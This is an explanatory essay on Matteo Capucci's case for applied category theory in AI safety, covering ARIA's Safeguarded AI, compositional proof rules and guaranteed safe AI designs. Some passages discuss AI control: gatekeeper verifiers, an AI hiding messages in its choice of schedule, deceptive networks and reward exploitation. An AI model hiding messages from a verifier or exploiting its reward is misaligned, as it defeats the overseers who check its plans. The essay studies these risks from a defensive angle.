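# Matteo Capucci's case for category theory in AI safety, and its critics

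## Who is Matteo Capucci, and why does he think category theory can help make AI safe?

Matteo Capucci is a mathematician who works in applied category theory, which uses a very abstract branch of mathematics for practical purposes such as modelling systems and designing software. As an independent researcher, he takes part in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its researchers want to describe safety-critical systems mathematically, let AI help run them, and prove that the systems will stay within agreed limits. Capucci thinks category theory can supply many of the tools. He has said little in public about AI safety as such, so his case comes mostly from technical papers, his homepage and one long blog comment.

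### Composing maps

A category consists of objects and maps between them. Whenever one map ends at the object where another starts, the two compose into a single map. nLab, an online reference work on category theory, gives sets and functions as a good example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the function f turns a forecast temperature into electricity demand, and g turns demand into the number of power stations that have to run. If f sends 0°C to 45 gigawatts and g sends 45 gigawatts to 90 stations, then the composite g ∘ f sends 0°C to 90 stations. If a third map h goes from stations to tonnes of fuel, joining f to g first gives the same result as joining g to h first. Every object also has a map that changes nothing, which more or less completes the definition.

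Applied category theorists like the definition of a category because it requires so little. The objects don't have to be sets, and the maps don't have to be functions. The objects can be interfaces (roughly, plugs and sockets) and the maps can be machines with an interface at each end, so composing means plugging one machine into the next. A theorem that relies only on the rules of composition then holds for functions, machines and anything else that obeys those rules.

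Engineers also want to know what the assembled system will do, which is harder than connecting its parts. Compositionality is the property that facts about a whole can be worked out from facts about its parts and how they are connected. In its simplest form, it often fails. For example, two generators that each run steadily alone may start to oscillate once a line joins them. On his homepage, Capucci describes emergence as the case where simply collating the behaviour of the parts gives the wrong answer, and one has to take the pattern of connection into account. He would like to measure such failures and correct for them, though he lists that line of research as dormant.

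A few more terms recur in his work and in the programme's. An open system receives inputs and shows outputs through an interface. A power station, for example, takes in control signals and puts out current. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system acts, such as the grid together with the weather and the customers. A specification says precisely which behaviours are acceptable, for example that the grid's frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* combines these ideas in proof certificates, which are arguments that a machine can check efficiently and that show that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification. As with the machines above, "composed" means that the controller is plugged into the model, and the proof is about the resulting system. For a large system, one would want to build that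 proof from proofs about the parts, which is a separate mathematical problem.

### From Glasgow to Safeguarded AI

Capucci came to AI safety through cybernetics. In *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023), he recalls moving to Glasgow in 2020 to start a doctorate. Jules Hedges, who had coined the term "categorical cybernetics" the year before, moved there at the same time. The University of Strathclyde dates Capucci's doctoral studentship from October 2020 to October 2024, but in March 2026 nLab still described him as completing his PhD under Neil Ghani.

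Cybernetics has meant many things, but Hedges, in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, defines it as "the control theory of complex systems". Control theory is the engineering discipline of keeping a system in a desired state by measuring and adjusting it. Hedges admits that the word "cybernetics" has been an academic embarrassment since it was hyped in the 1960s and 70s. Category theory is supposed to bring compositionality by default, models that are already half-way to being programs, and a disciplined way to relate models from different fields. Capucci's slides *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics* (2022) define cybernetics as "systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback" and give control theory, game theory and learning theory as examples. The bet is that a thermostat, a neural network in training and a player in a game have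 the same mathematical structure.

Capucci links his work to safety on his homepage, where he writes that string diagrams describe the systems and categorical logic is used "to impose guarantees on their behaviour". Both of his Safeguarded AI projects concern the logic. He leads *Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A Theory of Specification Languages*, which he values at more than £120,000, and collaborates on *Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML*, which he values at more than £500,000. ARIA lists both as active and seven of the programme's 22 theory projects as closed.

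In *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), the mathematician John Baez reprints ARIA's summary of the first project. The project is meant to produce a framework that classifies the logics people use to reason about complex systems and makes them work together. On a power grid, for example, one engineer might specify timing (the breaker opens within so many milliseconds of a fault), another probabilities (blackouts are rarer than one in so many years), and a third voltages that vary continuously. Each statement may be precise in its own language, but nobody can combine them into a claim about the whole grid without a translation that preserves their meaning.

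The second project, with Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, replaces true and false with quantities. Capucci argues on his homepage that the interesting statements about systems are seldom absolute, and instead concern how far apart two things are, how large an error is, or how likely a property is to hold. Under an ordinary specification, frequencies of 49.4 and 40 hertz both fail, but a quantitative logic can record that the second is far worse. This also suits machine learning, where training algorithms need a measure of the size of the error.

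By November 2025, Capucci also had a part in the programme's central theory. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, lists him with David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and Jason Brown among the people due to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole set-up by September 2026.

### Agents as controllers

Capucci gives his fullest account of what an agent is in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), which he wrote with Bruno Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel. They describe a process that exchanges signals with an environment while a controller sets its parameters. In their diagrams, the process runs horizontally and the controller sits above it.

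The first of the construction's two ingredients is parameters. An ordinary map goes from X to Y, whereas a parametrised map f: P × X → Y takes an extra input from a set P of possible settings. Following it with g: Q × Y → Z gives a map that sends (q, p, x) to g(q, f(p, x)). This composite has the parameters of both maps, and the notation shows which parameter belongs to which map.

The second ingredient is feedback. A lens is a pair of maps. One carries observations outward, from X to Y, and the other carries the environment's response back, from X × Y′ to X′. (The paper mostly uses optics, which generalise lenses.) With parameters added, the forward map becomes P × X → Y and the backward map becomes P × X × Y′ → P′ × X′. The controller learns about its choice of setting from the P′ part, and the X′ part goes to whatever is upstream.

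Training a neural network fits this directly. Take the smallest possible network, which multiplies its input x by a weight p. With x = 2 and p = 3, the forward map gives 6. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. The response from the environment is the slope of the loss, 6 − 10 = −4. The backward map turns this into a slope for the weight, 2 × (−4) = −8, and a slope for the input, 3 × (−4) = −12, which an earlier layer would receive as feedback. The controller is gradient descent, the standard training rule. It passes p forward unchanged and on the way back replaces it with p − α∇p, where ∇p is the slope for the weight and α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the new weight is 3.8 and the next output is 7.6, which is closer to 10.

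Changing the minus sign in gradient descent to a plus trains the same network toward the opposite goal. Capucci and colleagues use this to describe generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes fake samples and a discriminator scores each one by how unrealistic it looks. Gradient descent trains the generator and gradient ascent trains the discriminator, both using the same training signal.

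Game theorists usually ask where learning would settle, without modelling the learning itself. For this approach, the paper describes a controller by a selection relation, which specifies the moves x that a player finds acceptable in each context k. A context assigns an outcome to every possible move. For a player who maximises a payoff, x is acceptable exactly when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. Two players who choose independently are in equilibrium when each one's move is acceptable given the other's.

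The worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two separate controllers end at mutual defection. If a single controller makes both decisions and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the only solution is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4. The moves and payoffs are the same in both cases. Earlier work on open games, the compositional game theory that Hedges had helped to develop, did not separate decisions from the agents who make them. This approach does, so a modeller can change who controls the decisions without rebuilding the rest of the model. That is sensible for anyone who wants to check a plant before and after a learned controller takes over from human operators.

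Capucci and colleagues caution in a footnote that agency belongs to the model of a system, not to the system itself. A map from P × X to Y is just a function of two inputs until somebody interprets P as a controller's choice. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Capucci later reached a similar result in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which revisits Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that the simplest of the best regulators of a system must be a model of that system. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the new version shows that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates from sensory input. Unlike the original, the new theorem does not assume perfect knowledge of the system's state. But the beliefs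 are the observer's interpretation, and the theorem does not show that the agent stores them internally.

This is fine for control engineering, where the voltage just has to stay in range. It helps less with the worry that a trained model has goals of its own that its behaviour has not yet revealed. The framework lets one write down a controller with any goal, but it doesn't determine which goal to ascribe to a particular network.

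### "Next-gen control theory"

Capucci's fullest statement on AI safety is a comment he posted on 18 August 2025 at the n-Category Café, a mathematics blog. He was replying to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), in which Baez reported, with some misgivings, on a meeting in Bristol that month of 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme.

Capucci wrote, "At the end of the day, we are doing next-gen control theory". He sees the task as using machine learning methods, which he calls unreasonably effective, to manage and optimise safety-critical processes. Many industrial processes are chronically inefficient. His example is balancing electric grids, which he says human experts mostly still do, and on which much of the ecological transition depends. He expects this part of AI, unlike "glorified chatbots and automated misinformation", to change things for the better in the short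 to medium term. He complains that generative AI companies have taken over the term "AI", which used to cover a much broader field.

The category theorists' task is to build a toolkit for modelling systems and verifying them compositionally. Capucci says most of the ingredients already exist: model checking (the exhaustive search of a model for bad behaviour) in classical and neural versions, Baez and Kenny Courser's theory of composing open systems, languages for probabilities and quantities, and program verification. He says "the innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once."

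Capucci's claim, then, is that category theory is good for connecting other formal tools. This is believable, since a result from a model checker and a bound from a probabilistic language do not combine by themselves, and his own project on specification languages directly addresses this problem. But he does not test the claim in the comment. Control engineers have long had theorems about interconnected systems, and Capucci gives no case in which the categorical version achieves more or takes less work. He uses the grid to illustrate where the tools might be useful, and does not report that anyone has used them there.

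Capucci's comment doesn't discuss how to make language models honest, what they have learned internally, or how to keep a superhuman system under control. The programme has had broader ambitions than his. In an interview that Baez quotes in the same thread, its director, David Dalrymple, describes a "middle level of super intelligence", too dangerous to release but still possible to contain, which would design special-purpose agents with guarantees for particular uses. Another commenter, Alex, objected that neural networks can be deceptive and that filtering their outputs may not be enough without a theory of what goes on inside them. Baez answered that Dalrymple is designing the box and not the genie. Capucci did not respond to the objection. In March 2026, a user called Moby-Dick asked about category theory and alignment in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026).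 Baez replied that Safeguarded AI is "not exactly about" alignment, and that the idea is to tell an AI exactly what you want and check that it does exactly that. Another participant, Jonty Male, pointed to agent foundations, the search for exact definitions of agents and concepts, and linked a paper on the internal model principle that Capucci had co-written. Some of Capucci's mathematics may therefore matter to alignment research, but that argument is separate from the one about grids.

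The contrast Capucci drew with chatbots in 2025 no longer holds up well, because ARIA now wants to use the generative AI he set aside. ARIA observes that AI agents write software far faster than human engineers can, while the means of verifying it have not kept up. It wants many such agents to do the modelling and verifying.

### Baez's reasons for staying out

Baez is an unusual critic because the programme uses mathematics he helped to invent. In his first explanation, in February 2025, he said that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". He dislikes hot topics, and he thought that AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He also described how the start-up Symbolica raised more than $30 million, largely because of its categorical approach to deep learning, and then fired some of its category theorists after disagreements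 with the founder.

Baez gave the more careful version on 17 August, after a reader, Colin Rust, pressed him. Rust granted that all AI work is potentially dual use, meaning that a technique for safety may also make systems more capable, including at dangerous things. But he argued that somebody who aims at safety is more likely to promote it than somebody who aims at capability. Baez agreed and was glad that ARIA was paying for the safer kind of work, but he denied that these were the only options. A category theorist can also work on measures of biodiversity, or on software for modelling epidemics, as he does himself.

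He then undercut his own alternative by pointing out that his work on composing open systems, which his team uses for epidemics, had also helped inspire the double operadic theory of systems. This theory is Myers and Libkind's general framework for connecting systems, and it is now central to Safeguarded AI. That left him with three options: do powerful applied mathematics and nudge it towards good uses, avoid it altogether, or develop it without trying to influence how it is used. He was reluctant to choose the last, which seemed to him like "wilfully avoiding responsibility for the consequences of my actions". He wavered between the other two, because avoiding such work for a life spent on the mathematics of music would feel like shirking.

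In reply, Capucci agrees that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out nefarious uses of their work. But he thinks retreating to the ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society has entrusted to them. He says the best they can do is present their work in ways that encourage good applications, and be politically active. He grants that he may be "young and delusional", but believes more good than bad will come of it.

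This is a strong answer to the argument for staying out of AI. Baez's own career supports it, since he kept away from AI and his mathematics ended up there anyway. He could have prevented that only by giving up applied mathematics entirely, which he does not want to do either.

The argument from abstraction answers the worry about responsibility less well. It covers a theorem about double categories, which anyone can read and apply, but it does not obviously cover a toolkit for verifying controllers, which has a funder, intended users and chosen test cases. Capucci needs the work to be concrete enough to help balance a grid, and at that point its makers have some say over what it is good for and who gets help with it. A certificate would also not settle whether the specification was a decent one. The same methods could show that a weapon reliably hits what its owner selects. Capucci more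 or less concedes this when he says that technology empowers people and that using the power well is a political task. But his answer then depends mostly on the politics, and his comment does not say what category theorists in particular should do there.

Capucci and Baez are closer than their exchange makes them look. Framing the work to inspire good applications is a mild form of the nudging Baez was considering. In his comment, Capucci doesn't name any applications he would refuse to work on or any conditions he would want on the toolkit's release. Naming either would strengthen his argument.

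## How can a safety guarantee for a whole system be built from guarantees about its parts?

The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985. Engineers check that each part of a system meets stated guarantees about its outputs when stated assumptions about its inputs hold. Then they check that the parts' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. This can greatly reduce the number of states to check. If ten parts have a hundred states each, checking them separately covers 1,000 states, whereas the assembled system can have 10²⁰.

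*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) rebuilds this method in category theory. It is a fair test of Capucci's claim that category theory is good for connecting other formal tools, because the older method already works, so readers can see what the new version adds.

### Machines and wires

The parts in the paper are Moore machines, each with a set S of states and two functions. The update u: S × A → S maps the current state and an input in A to the next state. The view v: S → O maps the current state to an output in O. The output depends only on the state, so an input can't affect it until the next step.

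These two functions form a lens like the ones in Capucci's earlier work, with v carrying observations outward and u carrying inputs back. A wiring diagram, which draws the parts as boxes and the connections as wires, is also a lens, so connecting machines means composing lenses. The diagram's outward map computes the output of the whole from the outputs of the parts. Its backward map computes what each part receives from the parts' outputs and any input from outside.

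### Certifying the parts and the wiring

To certify a machine, one decides which states are safe, which inputs are allowed and which outputs to promise, and then proves two things:

- A safe state with an allowed input leads to a safe state.
- A safe state yields the promised output.

In symbols, φ(s) ∧ α(a) ⇒ φ(u(s, a)) and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)), where φ means safe, α means allowed and γ means promised. A machine that starts in a safe state and receives only allowed inputs therefore stays safe forever.

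Capucci and Myers noticed that these two implications have almost the same form as u and v. A certified machine is a Moore machine in another category, where every set has a marked subset and every function must send marked elements to marked elements. Composing lenses in that category composes the proofs along with the machines.

The wiring also needs a certificate. It must show that when the input from outside is allowed and the parts produce their promised outputs, every part receives an allowed input. It must also show that the parts' promised outputs imply the promised output of the whole. The first proof rule is that certified parts joined by certified wiring make a certified whole.

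As an example, two parts each store one number and output it. Part 1 updates s to 0.5s + a, with allowed inputs |a| ≤ 1 and safe states |s| ≤ 2. From a safe state, its next state has size at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so it stays safe. Part 2 updates t to 0.5t + s, with allowed inputs |s| ≤ 2 and safe states |t| ≤ 4. Its next state has size at most 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, so it stays safe too. In a cascade, part 1's output becomes part 2's input. That output stays within the range part 2 allows, so if both parts start in safe states, the cascade keeps |t| within 4 for any sequence of outside inputs within 1. The proof checks each part and the connection separately, without analysing both numbers at once.

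Replacing the outside input with feedback from t gives a = kt. Since |t| is at most 4, part 1 receives at most 4k, which is allowed if k = 0.25. Each part is safe only if the other is, but the one-step delay keeps the argument from being circular. If the states are safe now, the inputs are allowed now, so the states are safe at the next step. The rule certifies this loop with no margin, since a loop that starts at s = 2 and t = 4 stays exactly there.

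For k = 0.5, part 1 could receive an input of 2, so the wiring fails its check and the rule does not apply. The loop is unstable, even though the certificates for both parts are still true. From the same starting point, s goes to 3, then 3.5, then 4.25. In the long run, both numbers grow by about 21% a step, because the largest eigenvalue (the long-run growth factor) is 0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.21.

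A failed check doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. With k = −0.5 the loop is stable, and disturbances shrink by about 13% a step in the long run. The rule still doesn't apply, because the bounds limit only the sizes of s and t and so don't reflect the feedback's change of direction. Choosing different bounds doesn't help. If |s| ≤ A and |t| ≤ B, part 2 needs B ≥ 2A and part 1 needs A ≥ 2|k|B, and these conditions can't both hold once |k| exceeds 0.25. Finding a joint safe region for s and t could certify the loop, but that means analysing the two parts together.

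The second proof rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one. Suppose part 1 consists of two units, x and y, which update to 0.5y + a and 0.5x. Their sum updates to 0.5(x + y) + a, exactly as part 1 does in the simplified model. Adding the units before or after the update gives the same result, so the rule certifies the detailed model, with |x + y| ≤ 2 as its safe states. But the state x = 100, y = −99 then counts as safe because its sum is 1, so an engineer who cares about the load on each unit needs a different simplification. The two models must also match exactly, and the rule does not show whether the detailed model fits the real plant.

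### Continuous systems

Voltages and temperatures change continuously, so control engineers usually describe them with differential equations. An open differential equation has the form ẋ = f(x, a), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and a is an input. For these systems, the paper's safety property is input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if the effect of its starting state fades over time and the size of the input limits any remaining deviation from equilibrium.

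Engineers can prove this without solving the equation if they find a suitable Lyapunov function, a kind of energy φ(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change must be at most α(a) − κ(φ(x)), where α measures the size of the input and κ increases from zero without limit. The energy then falls whenever it is large compared with the input. For ẋ = −x + a, φ(x) = x² works because its rate of change, 2x(−x + a), is never more than −x² + a².

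Capucci and Myers fit this into their scheme by replacing true and false with numbers. The Lyapunov function replaces the safe states, α replaces the allowed inputs, and "is at least" replaces "implies". But composition now uses up some of the decay, and they call this amount the slack.

Slack matters when x feeds into a second equation, ẏ = −y + x, with energy y². This energy changes at a rate of at most −y² + x². Adding the bounds for the two parts gives −y² + a², because the second part's input term, x², cancels the first part's decay term, −x². The total is then no longer guaranteed to fall when x is large. Doubling the first energy before adding solves the problem. The rate of change of 2x² + y² is at most −x² − y² + 2a², which is at most −½(2x² + y²) + 2a². Half of the decay is left, which is enough to prove that the pair is stable. The pair was stable all along, but the proof needed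 the right scaling. A person or program still has to find energy functions that leave enough slack.

### What the categorical version adds

None of these examples requires category theory. Computer scientists applied assume-guarantee reasoning to modular systems long before this paper, and Sontag had already shown that a chain of input-to-state stable systems is itself input-to-state stable.

Capucci and Myers add a single proof that covers many kinds of system, so the two proof rules don't have to be proved again for each kind. In an ordinary Moore machine, an update gives a single next state. In other kinds of machine, it could give a set of possible next states or a probability distribution over them. To get the rules for such a machine, one specifies what counts as a change of state and when a change counts as safe, then checks that these definitions fit together. Both rules then follow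 from a general theorem.

The theorem is set in the double operadic theory of systems, which Libkind and Myers (2025) developed in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* because different problems call for different notions of "system". An operad is an algebraic structure whose operations combine several things into one, as a wiring diagram combines machines. The theory is "double" because it also includes maps between systems, such as simplifications. Earlier categorical frameworks left these maps out, restricted them to systems with identical interfaces, or obscured the wiring. A framework for both proof rules needs wiring and maps, because the first rule concerns the wiring and the second concerns the maps.

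This would be useful for a system as mixed as a power grid, but the paper has no example that joins systems of different kinds, which a real grid would require. The case of differential equations, which control engineers would probably care about most, also does not follow from the general theorem. Capucci and Myers had to construct it separately, partly because slack does not fit into the lens construction.

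Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to later work. They also want to go beyond safe states to more general properties of behaviour over time, such as every fault eventually clearing.

Related work on ordinary software is further along. Aberlé (2026), in *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory*, proves that verified program modules compose along wiring diagrams, and has formalised the whole framework in Agda, a programming language that checks proofs. One example builds a program that appends one list to another, and assembles its correctness proof from proofs about its pieces. This task is far simpler than running a power station, but the example shows that a computer can carry out this kind of composition.

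In the slides *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*, Hedges (2022) discusses his experience with open games and repeats his main conclusion from 2020: "Realising the promised benefits of ACT [applied category theory] is still hard." He adds that it requires detailed dialogue between theorists and domain experts, which takes a lot of resources.

### Can proofs about parts miss what the whole does?

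A more basic objection from safety engineers is that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because they arise from how the components, including people, interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes this argument, following the engineer Nancy Leveson.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states a version of this as a theorem. A forbidden result may require two capabilities together. For example, if one agent can read confidential records and another can send messages outside the company, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera concludes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee about the system.

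That is true, and the loop with k = 0.5 is another example. But it isn't an objection to Capucci and Myers, whose rule also requires a certificate for the wiring. Spera's better point is that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed arrangement against a property chosen in advance, whereas AI agents may keep acquiring capabilities. This is a serious limitation for agents that pick up new tools as they work, but it matters less for a power station, where the connections rarely change. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks had a step that needed two or more capabilities at once, though this figure doesn't measure how often such combinations cause harm.

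Testing components in pairs isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory. The experimenters took three updates at a time and tried all eight combinations. In some cases the system stayed safe with any one or two of the updates and failed only with all three. The wiring check in Capucci and Myers's rule covers all the guarantees together, so it would not miss an unsafe triple just because every pair was safe. But it needs a stated guarantee for each component, which may be hard to get for a trained network.

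Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that an agent's safety cannot always be verified. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. They also argue that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

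Their theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every agent, but not proofs about particular systems. Assume-guarantee reasoning isn't meant to settle every case, and it doesn't settle k = −0.5. Unlike a general-purpose predictor, engineers can respond to a failed check by changing the design until it passes, for example by lowering k.

*Logic of Behavior*, a chapter from a course text on applied category theory, gives another reply to the worry about wholes. It points out that emergence concerns what we can predict rather than what is possible. A double pendulum is chaotic, and so very hard to predict, although neither of its pendulums is chaotic alone. But the set of positions and velocities it could have is completely understood. A safety guarantee only has to show that a system stays out of the bad states, which can be much easier than predicting what it will do.

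### Does it help to measure emergence?

Capucci takes the objection seriously, and he and Hedges have organised a workshop on non-compositionality in complex systems. In Capucci's account, a map takes compatible behaviours of the parts to behaviours of the whole, and emergence means that this map isn't invertible. Typically, the whole has behaviours that don't come from any compatible behaviours of the parts.

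Hedges, who set applied category theorists the "grand challenge" of measuring such failures, has used paths through a network as an example. For instance, a road map might be cut in two along a border that runs through the towns b, c and d. The western half has one-way roads from a to b and from c to d, and the eastern half has one-way roads from b to c and from d to e. No route through the west followed by a route through the east leads from a to e, but on the full map a driver can make the trip by crossing the border three times. Jade Master, another category theorist, remarked in the same discussion that any loop makes the emergent behaviour infinite, since a path can go round it any number of times.

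Some kinds of behaviour compose exactly. In his 2022 slides, Capucci notes that one can work out the fixed points (states that an update leaves unchanged) of a composite Moore machine from those of its parts. This works for the loop with k = 0.5, whose only fixed point is s = t = 0. But knowing the fixed point isn't enough to show that the system moves away from it.

Capucci has also helped develop a measure of compositional failure. In *Failures of Compositionality*, Bumpus, Capucci and colleagues (2024) attach data to each piece of a system and ask whether local data that agree wherever the pieces overlap always come from data on the whole. Their measure is a version of cohomology, a tool topologists use to detect holes. It collects all the matching local data and counts those that come from the whole as zero, so the measure is zero exactly when matching local data always come from the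 whole.

For example, suppose a model gives every grid, connected or not, a single frequency, and two separate islands run at 50 and 49.8 hertz. The islands share no boundary where their frequencies could differ, but no single frequency fits both, so the measure records the 0.2 hertz gap.

Here the parts have data that the whole cannot accommodate. In the road map example, the whole could do something that the parts didn't show, and such unexpected behaviour is the bigger worry for safety. *How Nice is this Functor?* (Bumpus, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that problem with measures for certain maps of the sort Hedges described.

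Neither measure removes the difficulty, and Bumpus, Capucci and colleagues grant that quantifying a failure may seem "of little practical use" without general methods for fixing it. A good repair would make the data compose and keep the same yes-or-no answers without making the problem too much larger. They show that no method can do this for every problem unless the W-hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes, collapses. They found one class of problems for which a computer can calculate the obstruction efficiently, but it is not yet clear which practical problems belong to it.

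Engineers could still use a good measure to decide which connections to distrust and focus their work there. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a controller on a real plant. For now, an engineer whose loop fails the check has to change the design or look for a better proof.

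## Can the world be modelled and safety specified well enough for the proofs to matter?

The proof rules that Capucci and Myers developed require someone to supply a model of a plant and a list of its safe states. If the model is wrong, a valid proof can certify a dangerous plant. Safeguarded AI belongs to a family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, that try to manage this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

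### Checking an AI's output before using it

Under this scheme, a powerful AI only proposes plans, such as a schedule for power stations, and the verifier checks whether each plan meets the specification in the world model. Only plans that pass the check go ahead, so people in the field call this a gatekeeper. Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its plan.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes two refinements. The first addresses the risk that an AI might hide a message in its choice among several acceptable schedules. If the verifier also requires a proof that only one solution exists, the AI can only give that solution or decline. The second is to pair the AI with a simpler backup controller. The verifier then only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety.

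Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Specifications run up to level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want. A limit on a grid's frequency would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. The paper's examples range from translating computer code to a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering, and Capucci's industrial processes are much closer to the code translation.

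### One language for many models

Modelling a real grid or supply chain takes several kinds of mathematics, and engineers already have a modelling language for each. In its May 2026 programme thesis, ARIA bets on category theory rather than any one of these languages, because picking one would limit what the tools could later cover. ARIA argues that Petri nets, electronic circuits and string diagrams are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related under specific rules.

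A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Ink & Switch, a research lab that keeps a notebook for the programme, extends such nets to model an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. In such a net, a token could represent a hospital's gas tank and carry the amount of gas left. The amount falls continuously, following a differential equation, until a truck arrives after a random delay. A neural network could decide when to send the truck. ARIA treats the network mathematically as just another continuous function, but says the software should record its internal structure so that verification runs faster.

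ARIA compares its ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which most databases still use. The comparison is a good one, and it extends to a limitation that ARIA doesn't mention. A relational database lets many programs query the same tables, but it stores false entries as readily as true ones. Similarly, a common modelling language would let engineers join a weather model to a grid model and see the assumptions in each, but it wouldn't make either model accurate.

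### A bound on harm

ARIA's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. One way to write it is:

P(harm | plan) ≤ P(harm | nothing) + ε, in every model under consideration.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that harm means the grid's frequency leaving its permitted range within the next hour, doing nothing means keeping the current schedule, and ε is 0.1 percentage points. In ordinary weather, the current schedule carries a 0.2% risk and the AI's new schedule 0.1%. In a storm, the risks are 2% and 2.3%. The new schedule fails because 2.3% exceeds the storm limit of 2.1%.

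If forecasters put the chance of a storm at 10%, the new schedule would cut the overall risk from 0.38% to 0.32%. The schedule still fails the specification, because the limit has to hold in each model separately. This requirement suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the models. ARIA wants its language to handle both Knightian uncertainty and ordinary probability.

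The difficult decisions are about definitions. If "doing nothing" meant switching off all control, the grid would almost certainly fail, so nearly any schedule would pass. A schedule that kept the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital would pass too, unless the specification counted that as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. An AI that maximises an open-ended reward always has more reward to pursue, and may exploit whatever the reward leaves out.

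### Why Capucci wants degrees of truth

A yes-or-no specification is awkward for training a neural network, though it may be fine for a final check. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of robustness, which requires that a small change in a network's input change its output by no more than some limit. With a limit of 0.1, a network whose output moves by 0.099 passes and a nearly identical one whose output moves by 0.101 fails.

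Engineers translate the specification into a loss that measures the error during training, which requires an arithmetic version of words like "and". Suppose a controller must keep both frequency and voltage in range, and it misses by 2 units on frequency and 1 on voltage. The obvious translation of "and" takes the larger violation, so the loss is 2. Training then corrects only the frequency violation until it is no larger than the voltage violation.

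*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the maximum of a and b with (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), where p sets how strict the logic is. As p grows, the formula approaches the maximum. With p = 1, the combined violation is 2.31, and 73% of the training signal goes to frequency and 27% to voltage.

The drawback is that stating the same requirement twice now raises the score, by 0.69 when p = 1. Some such oddity is unavoidable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation can ignore repetition, give the same answer however the terms are grouped, and always respond to a change in either term.

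The soft score can't serve as a certificate either. A negative score means a requirement holds, but if frequency and voltage both score −0.1, the formula for "and" with p = 1 gives +0.59, which looks like a violation. With "or", a specification can look satisfied when neither option holds. So a separate program has to check the strict version after training.

Flinkow and colleagues did this with small image classifiers. In one test, the network had to give a handwritten digit the same label when every pixel changed slightly. The verifier proved this for 46% of the images it checked when the network had trained with the new logic, 10% with an older logic called DL2, and none with the five other logics. They also ran an automated search for counterexamples, and the results are good evidence for wanting proofs as well as tests. Under one of the older logics, the search found no counterexample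 for about 95% of images, but the verifier then found counterexamples for nearly all the images it checked.

The new logic did less well on other tests. It tied with an older logic on a simpler robustness test. When a classifier had to avoid reporting opposite faces of a die as both visible, the verifier confirmed only 15% of cases. The 46% result also varied widely between training runs. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative" and have not proved how low the loss must be for the strict specification to hold.

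Capucci and colleagues prove an exact link between the loss and a degree of satisfaction, but only for specifications without phrases like "for every input". Specifying robustness requires such a phrase. An earlier idea of Capucci's, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as promising, is to treat "for every" as a kind of average that can lean towards the worst case. Checking that idea by computer would be harder, because it involves real analysis and probability.

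### Does a proof about a model say anything about the world?

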